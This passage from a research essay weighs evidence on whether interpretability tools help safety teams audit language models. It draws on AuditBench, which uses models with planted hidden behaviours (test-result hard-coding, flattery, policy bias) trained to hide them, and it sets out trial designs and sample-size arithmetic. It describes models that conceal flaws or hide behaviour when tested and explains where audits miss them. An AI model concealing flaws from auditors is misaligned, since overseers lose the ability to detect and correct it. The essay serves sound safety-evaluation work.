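| Assisted text completion | A second AI writes many text openings, which the model continues outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | A second AI sets up many conversations, in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | A second AI supplies the first words of many replies, which the model has to continue | 51.6% |
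| Petri summaries | Another auditing system provides summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal numbers to push it towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked through the model's inputs and outputs. On average, tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and hadn't been penalised for confessing. They made almost no difference for the corresponding models trained on conversations. Where the researchers had penalised confessions, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

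Even the gains may be slightly overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined the tools on 12 of the 56 models in the results. All 12 were trained without the penalty.

The agent often failed to reach the answer even when a tool gave it useful information. For models that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also neglected some tools, and didn't use the basic version of text completion at all in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A tool can therefore look informative in a separate test and still not help an auditor.

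### What the agent stands for

An AI auditor stands in for a human one, so the participant check applies to it too. Haiku 4.5 doesn't get bored or defend its reputation, and it has no colleagues to contradict it. A trained analyst might have understood what the programming features meant, or wasted a week on a misleading label. *AuditBench* didn't have human auditors do the same tasks, so it can't show whether they would produce the same ranking of tools.

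An agent's success may also depend on details of the set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns in its subtitle that automated auditing can be sensitive to the context the auditor receives. In one condition, the auditor could read transcripts of the model's earlier work, but long passages were cut off at 600 characters unless it asked for the rest. An agent that didn't ask could miss evidence that a person scrolling through the full transcript would see.

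In one situation, though, the agent is the intended user. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that capable agents could help audit new models before release. If a safety team delegates part of its search to an agent, *AuditBench* tests something close to how the team would actually use the agent. The team would still need to know how well people judge the agent's reports, which *AuditBench* doesn't measure.

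### Planted flaws and natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small part of its internals in a recognisable way. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. A successful strategy is to look for concepts that are active as the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation.

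This strategy fails when the cause of a behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt, because there is nothing unusual to pick out. That may be why the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help agents predict the effects of editing a prompt, although the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. The tools still did not help after an AI spent a night improving the instructions and settings for each one. A dangerous flaw from a model's general training might resemble the behaviours in auditing games, the effects of prompt edits, or neither.

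Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. In these games, researchers train the models not to disclose their flaws, while a natural flaw may be obvious. Even in *AuditBench*, the agent reliably caught some behaviours, such as flattery, just by chatting with the model. We therefore don't know whether to adjust the success rates up or down to estimate how often a team would find a natural flaw.

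In *AuditBench*, every model has a flaw, and the auditor knows there is one to find. An audit succeeds if at least one of ten guesses is right, with no penalty for the wrong ones. A safety team doesn't know whether there is anything to find, has to decide when to stop looking, and can't give its employer ten guesses in the hope that one is right.

How often an audit's reports are right depends on how many of the audited models are flawed. Suppose a team's procedure identifies the flaw in 58% of flawed models, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and reports a flaw in 10% of sound ones. The 10% is invented because *AuditBench* includes no sound models on which to measure it. If every model is flawed, every report concerns a flawed model. If only 50 models in 1,000 are flawed, the procedure flags 29 of those and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 77% of its reports are false alarms. Of the 876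 models that pass, 21 are flawed, so passing the audit lowers the chance of a flaw only from 5% to 2.4%.

### Why safety teams might be misled less

The best-supported reason to expect safety teams to respond differently from crowdworkers is their knowledge. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, this analysis was unplanned and the related correlations were weak. For example, the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. Knowing about machine learning also doesn't guarantee that someone understands a given tool. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant in the charts for single predictions, despite having access to a tutorial.

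Teams can also check a tool's reading in other ways, such as by questioning the model, and *AuditBench* contains an encouraging example. On one model biased against AI regulation, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features suggested government and AI policy as a topic, and the agent then asked the model about it. If the suggestion had been wrong, those questions could have shown that.

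But a bad suggestion can take up time even if it can be checked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these runs used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They missed behaviours that the agent usually found by chatting with the model.

Colleagues who object may prevent mistakes, but none of this evidence compares groups with individuals. The child-protection teams in Colorado discussed every case and did well with an algorithm's score, but no social workers decided alone for comparison. Colleagues who all read the same misleading display may make the same mistake. They are probably most useful when they have different evidence, as in the sandbagging game, where the investigators divided up the methods.

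There is no direct evidence that having weeks instead of minutes to make a decision helps a safety team catch an AI's errors. In the experiments on stakes, people who took longer over a decision were not reliably better at catching them.

### Why they might be misled more

If flaws are rare, analysts may come to expect clean results and look less carefully. This is plausible, but neither the auditing games nor *AuditBench* can test it, because both always include a flaw. Even if analysts stay just as careful, a larger share of their alarms will be false when flaws are rare.

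Lack of feedback is another plausible reason, though no direct evidence supports it. The fraud analysts lacked feedback only during the experiment, whereas a safety team may never learn that a tool it trusts misses a certain kind of flaw.

Teams may also be attached to their tools, especially ones that they or their colleagues built. The evidence for this is indirect, and none of it concerns safety teams. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, without fully understanding them. In the research that Suh and colleagues cite, the overconfident domain experts had helped to design the methods. A safety team that has spent a year on a tool likewise has more reason to believe in it than a new user does.

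Finally, a model that recognises tests can weaken the team's other checks. Teams usually verify an interpretation of a model's internals by testing whether the model behaves as the interpretation predicts. If the model hides the behaviour during the test, an accurate warning may look like a false alarm.

Safety teams are probably harder to mislead than crowdworkers on questions they can settle by running the model. They lose most of this advantage on other questions, where the reasons to expect them to do worse matter more.

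### Grading three familiar findings

None of the three findings below is strong enough to predict how large an effect would be in a safety team, so the table grades only the two weaker claims.

| Finding | Can it happen in a safety team? | Can we predict the direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings diverge from performance | Almost certainly | Partly: confidence is more likely to be too high than too low |
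| Explanations raise over-reliance | Yes | No |
| One type of explanation beats another | Yes | No, with the possible exception of tools that contain no relevant information |

The finding about ratings carries over best because it has appeared with very different people and tools. Crowdworkers gave higher trust ratings to explanations that led them to miss more errors. Fraud analysts became surer of their decisions without making better ones, and data scientists felt confident while missing most of the planted problems. A safety team's enthusiasm for a tool is therefore poor evidence that the tool works. It is still some evidence, since people in Kaur and colleagues' survey who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

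Whether explanations would increase over-reliance in a safety team is much less certain. Explanations helped factory workers and people solving mazes catch more of the AI's errors, while radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of them. The most likely reason is how easily people could see the error. Readings of a language model's internals usually give an analyst little to check by eye, which suggests a higher risk of over-reliance than with the factory workers' circuit boards. But this is an inference from other tasks, and a safety team might instead use its tools too little, as two of Kaur and colleagues' 11 participants did and the agent in *AuditBench* often did.

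Rankings of explanation methods deserve the least weight. People did better with LIME than with SHAP on one task and worse on another. In *AuditBench*, whether a tool helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models, even with the same auditor and task. For the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Even a ranking from skilled participants may not apply to a safety team. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, whether or not the researchers had swapped the feature names. But a GAM is a type of model, so a team examining a finished language model can't choose it. A simulation can still help such a team rule out uninformative tools.

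## Designing a study whose results would hold for safety teams

Researchers could run a trial to determine whether an interpretability tool is worth using in a safety team's work, but they would need several dozen specialists and a set of specially prepared models.

### The decision and the models

The design starts with the decision the tool is meant to improve. A safety team advises on whether to release a model, so participants should give the same kind of advice. For example, each participant could spend a day examining a model, then recommend releasing it or holding it back and name any flaw they found. Someone can interpret a tool's output correctly and still give bad advice, so the study should measure the advice, even though asking what the output means would be easier.

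Researchers can score the recommendations only if they know which models are flawed. Specialists have probably read about natural flaws that came to light after a release, so researchers will have to plant most of the flaws. The tool's builders shouldn't plant them, and they should finish the tool before anyone tries it on the study's models, so that nobody can adjust it to suit those models.

Some of the models in the study have to be sound. Suppose people catch 50% of flaws with their usual methods and 70% with the tool, but the share of sound models they wrongly flag also rises from 10% to 20%. If every model in the study is flawed, the study can't measure false alarms, and the tool looks like a clear improvement. Among 1,000 models of which 50 are flawed, people using the tool would catch 10 more flaws and hold back 95 more sound models. The tool is then worth using only if missing a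 flaw is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

The sound models also need extra training, but on harmless material. Otherwise, participants might identify the flawed models from traces of their narrow training without finding the flaw.

A realistically low share of flawed models would be impractical. At 5%, for example, only 91 of 1,820 verdicts would be on flawed models. Making half the models flawed is more efficient, and reporting catches and false alarms separately lets readers reweight the results for a lower share. However, reweighting can't correct for any extra suspicion participants develop because half the models they see are flawed.

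### Three groups

One group works with its usual methods, another adds the tool, and a third adds a placebo version of it. The usual methods should include any AI agents the team already uses, because removing them would make the new tool look better than it is.

Comparing the tool with the usual methods shows whether a team should adopt it, and comparing it with the placebo shows whether its content made the difference. For a tool that describes a model's internals in words, the placebo could show descriptions from an unrelated conversation in the same format. The fraud analysts rated their placebos poorly, so a placebo has to be plausible. Researchers can warn all participants that some versions are unreliable, which may make them distrust the real tool, or they can conceal this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires researchers who conceal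 it to get an ethics board's approval and explain the concealment to participants afterwards.

All three groups should get the same number of hours and the same length of training. If only the tool group gets a day's instruction in finding flaws, any advantage it shows may come from the instruction rather than the tool. Time spent on the tool should come out of the time for other tests, as it would at work.

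Keeping the groups apart is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological risks, warns that participants who know each other may share information, and that people assigned to work without AI may use it after hours. Safety specialists often know each other, and colleagues in the same office are almost certain to talk. Researchers can assign each office to a single group, but then they need many offices.

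The AI systems can also change during the trial. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run, or were running, trials of how AI access changes human performance. It identifies nine problems and classes only this one as specific to language models. Researchers can prevent it by using fixed versions of the models, the tool and any AI agents, but the result then applies to those versions, which may be out of date when the trial ends.

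### What to record and what to settle beforehand

For each model, researchers should record the participant's verdict, the time taken and the participant's estimate of the probability that the model is flawed. Readers can use these estimates to apply their own view of how much worse a missed flaw is than a false alarm.

The graders who judge whether a participant named the right flaw shouldn't know which group the report came from. Participants who used the tool will probably mention it in their reports, so someone who isn't grading should remove those references first.

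Logs of tool use help explain the result, because participants may hardly use a tool they are given, as often happened with the agent in *AuditBench*. The main analysis should still count these participants in the tool group, since a team can provide a tool but can't guarantee that its analysts will use it.

Researchers should choose the main outcome, the main comparison and the rules for excluding participants before they collect data, and publish these choices. A study with three outcomes and three pairs of groups has nine possible comparisons. If the tool had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The plan should also state the smallest improvement that would justify using the tool.

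*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its protocol with volunteers, concludes that statistical power makes no sense as a goal for studies of this kind. It favours a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour over hypothesis testing, arguing that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A safety team often does need one, both about a model and about whether to spend its time on a tool, but description is still valuable. If the tool makes no difference, screen recordings and interviews can show whether people ignored it, misread it or found nothing useful in it.

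### Two sets of standards

Amarasinghe and colleagues name four requirements for testing whether explanations are useful in practice:

- a real task, with a measure of success that reflects what the organisation wants
- real data from the setting where people will use the tool
- real users, who do the task professionally
- sound inference, which includes suitable comparison groups, enough data and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

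*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, included the first three and recommended comparison groups separately. The fraud experiment met the first three better than the fourth. It had only three analysts, so the researchers had to randomise purchases instead of people. They acknowledge that an ideal experiment would randomise both.

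Like the four requirements, the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* call for measures that match the decision, comparison groups that isolate the effect, and adequate samples. They also cover much that the requirements leave out, such as publishing the study plan in advance, hiding group assignments from graders, and disclosing conflicts of interest.

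Researchers could follow all 33 guidelines in a trial with students and a toy task, as long as they defined the population and limited their claims to it. The four requirements would rule that trial out as evidence of practical usefulness. None of the guidelines covers the mix of flawed and sound cases, although false alarms depend on it. The framework's creators also say that nobody has tested whether following it improves research.

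Neither standard fits safety work perfectly. Using real data would mean testing teams on models with natural flaws, and nobody can score a team's verdicts on those models unless the flaws are already known. Planting flaws is a compromise, and researchers can reduce the risk by planting them in several different ways.

The two sources also differ on how strong the evidence must be. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a significance level of 10%, while the guidelines set 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI. The 0.5% level suits a general claim that other teams will rely on. A team deciding whether to try a cheap tool for a month could reasonably accept 10%, because it can stop using the tool.

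### How many people

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *n* is the number of independent verdicts per group. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a rise in correct verdicts from 50% to 70%, each group needs

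*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 91.

Verdicts by the same person aren't independent, because a skilled analyst tends to be right about many models. Researchers allow for this by multiplying *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of verdicts per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If each person judges ten models and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 172 verdicts, or 18 people, so a study with three groups needs 54 people.

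| Rise to detect | Significance level | Independent verdicts per group | Verdicts per group at ten per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 5% | 91 | 172 | 18 |
| 50% to 70% | 0.5% | 154 | 291 | 30 |
| 50% to 65% | 5% | 167 | 317 | 32 |
| 50% to 65% | 0.5% | 283 | 537 | 54 |
| 50% to 60% | 5% | 385 | 731 | 74 |

The size of the expected effect matters most. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning the study around the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They treat published effects as upper bounds, since small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. They also warn against taking the expected effect from a pilot study, which is better for estimating how much results vary and how many people drop out.

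The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2, though its figures are for groups of students rather than repeated verdicts by one person. Over that range, the study in the first row of the table would need 10 to 26 people per group. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* says this method needs care in small samples, where researchers may have to simulate the trial or recruit a few extra participants. So 18 is a minimum even if the correlation is 0.1.

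If half the models are flawed, someone who released every model would be right 50% of the time, so the starting figure of 50% makes more sense as the share of flawed models that people catch. Only five of each person's ten verdicts then count, which lowers the design effect to 1.4, and each group needs 127 verdicts on flawed models, or 26 people. Even that trial could easily miss a rise in false alarms from 10% to 20%, because detecting it takes 197 independent verdicts on sound models.

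A trial with 18 people per group would also leave the size of the benefit uncertain. If correct verdicts rose by 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 34.

This calculation also ignores differences between models. Suppose the tool's benefit varies from one model to another with a standard deviation of 20 points. If everyone judges the same ten models, the choice of models adds an uncertainty of about ±12 points to any claim about models in general, however many people take part. With 40 models, of which each person judges ten, that uncertainty falls to about ±6 points. Preparing more models may therefore be a better use of money than recruiting more people.

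The number of participants isn't unusual for this kind of research. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, but most recruited whoever was easy to reach. Finding 54 safety specialists with ten free days each would probably take several organisations. Longer audits would be even harder to arrange, because each group would need 91 people if each person spent several weeks on a single model. The main trial will therefore have to use short audits, but researchers could add a few long ones to see whether people work differently with more time.

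### When each person works with and without the tool

In a crossover design, each person judges some models with the tool and others without it, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If *m* is now the number of verdicts per person in each condition, the design effect becomes

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* − *m* × *η*,

where *η* is the correlation between a person's verdicts in different conditions. With five verdicts in each condition and both correlations at 0.1, it is 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The trial then needs 82 verdicts per condition, or 17 people in total, compared with 36 in two separate groups. If some people benefit from the tool much more than others, *η* will be lower and the saving smaller. At *η* = 0.05, the trial needs 21 people.

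Testing each participant both with and without the tool carries a risk, because people improve with practice. Suppose participants judge 50% of models correctly at first, the tool adds 20 points, and practice adds 5 points in the second half. If everyone starts without the tool, as the fraud analysts started without the AI, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, and the 5 points from practice are wrongly attributed to the tool. If half the participants start with the tool, the practice effect cancels out.

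Some learning doesn't cancel out. The tool may teach people what flaws look like, so that they stay better at finding flaws after the tool is taken away. The results below assume they keep half of the tool's benefit.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the tool | 70% with it | 65% without it |
| Start without the tool | 50% without it | 75% with it |

The average is 72.5% with the tool and 57.5% without it, so a real benefit of 20 points appears as 15. Analyzing only the first half would give the correct figure, but it would use half the data and couldn't compare each person with themselves.

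A crossover design works better for a tool that speeds up a familiar check than for one that changes how people think about models. Participants need different models in each half, because they would already know where to find the flaws they found in the first half. The placebo needs a separate group, because people who have used the real tool may recognise the placebo.

### What crowdworkers can still do

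Specialists are scarce, so researchers can look for problems with the tools and tasks before recruiting any. They can first use simulated participants to rule out tools whose output contains no relevant information, then test the rest on crowdworkers. A crowdworker study can show whether people overlook a warning, confuse two colours or read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of danger. It can also reveal tasks so easy or so hard that no tool could make a difference.

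Researchers can discard an explanation that nobody understands because of its wording or layout. If an explanation requires technical knowledge, a few specialists should look at it before researchers reject it. Crowdworkers may not understand a feature labelled "hard-coded test results", for example, even though it would immediately alert a programmer.

Crowdworkers are also useful for finding out why an effect occurs. Suppose analysts follow a tool's wrong readings, and researchers suspect this is because the analysts see the reading before forming their own view. The researchers could give several hundred crowdworkers simple cases and vary only whether they see the reading before or after judging the case themselves. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* warns that replacing real users with inexperienced ones gives little insight into how explanations will work in practice. This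 warning is too pessimistic about simple visual tasks, where crowdworkers gained about as much from heatmaps as factory workers did, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with specialists.

A small study can give good evidence that specialists make an error less often than crowdworkers, but it can't show that they never make it. Suppose 40% of crowdworkers misread a score. If specialists misread it equally often, the chance that none of ten would do so is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, so ten correct readings would be strong evidence that specialists do better. But if 10% of specialists misread the score, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes among ten.

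Testing whether a tool helps specialists and crowdworkers equally requires a large sample. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. A study of ten specialists can show whether they make the same obvious mistakes as crowdworkers, but measuring how much the tool improves their decisions requires the full trial.

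### Signs of a failed design

A bigger sample can't fix some design flaws, such as the lack of a comparison group that has everything except the tool being tested. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues for this reason. Five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with an AI's predictions and SHAP explanations. They did better with the AI, but they were never given the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

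A study in which every model is flawed can't show how often the tool leads to false alarms. Researchers can fix this by testing the same tool on sound models, provided they recruit new participants who don't know that the earlier models were all flawed.

A study that reports only ratings can't show whether a team's advice will improve. If the researchers kept the participants' verdicts, they may still be able to score them.

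Using a tool's builders as the expert participants in a study is a problem because they want the tool to succeed and know its quirks better than any other user would. Their results may be a fair guide for a laboratory where the builders also examine the models, as long as the comparison group is just as practised in its own methods. For any other team, the study needs participants who had no part in building the tool and who learned it from the instructions that team would receive.
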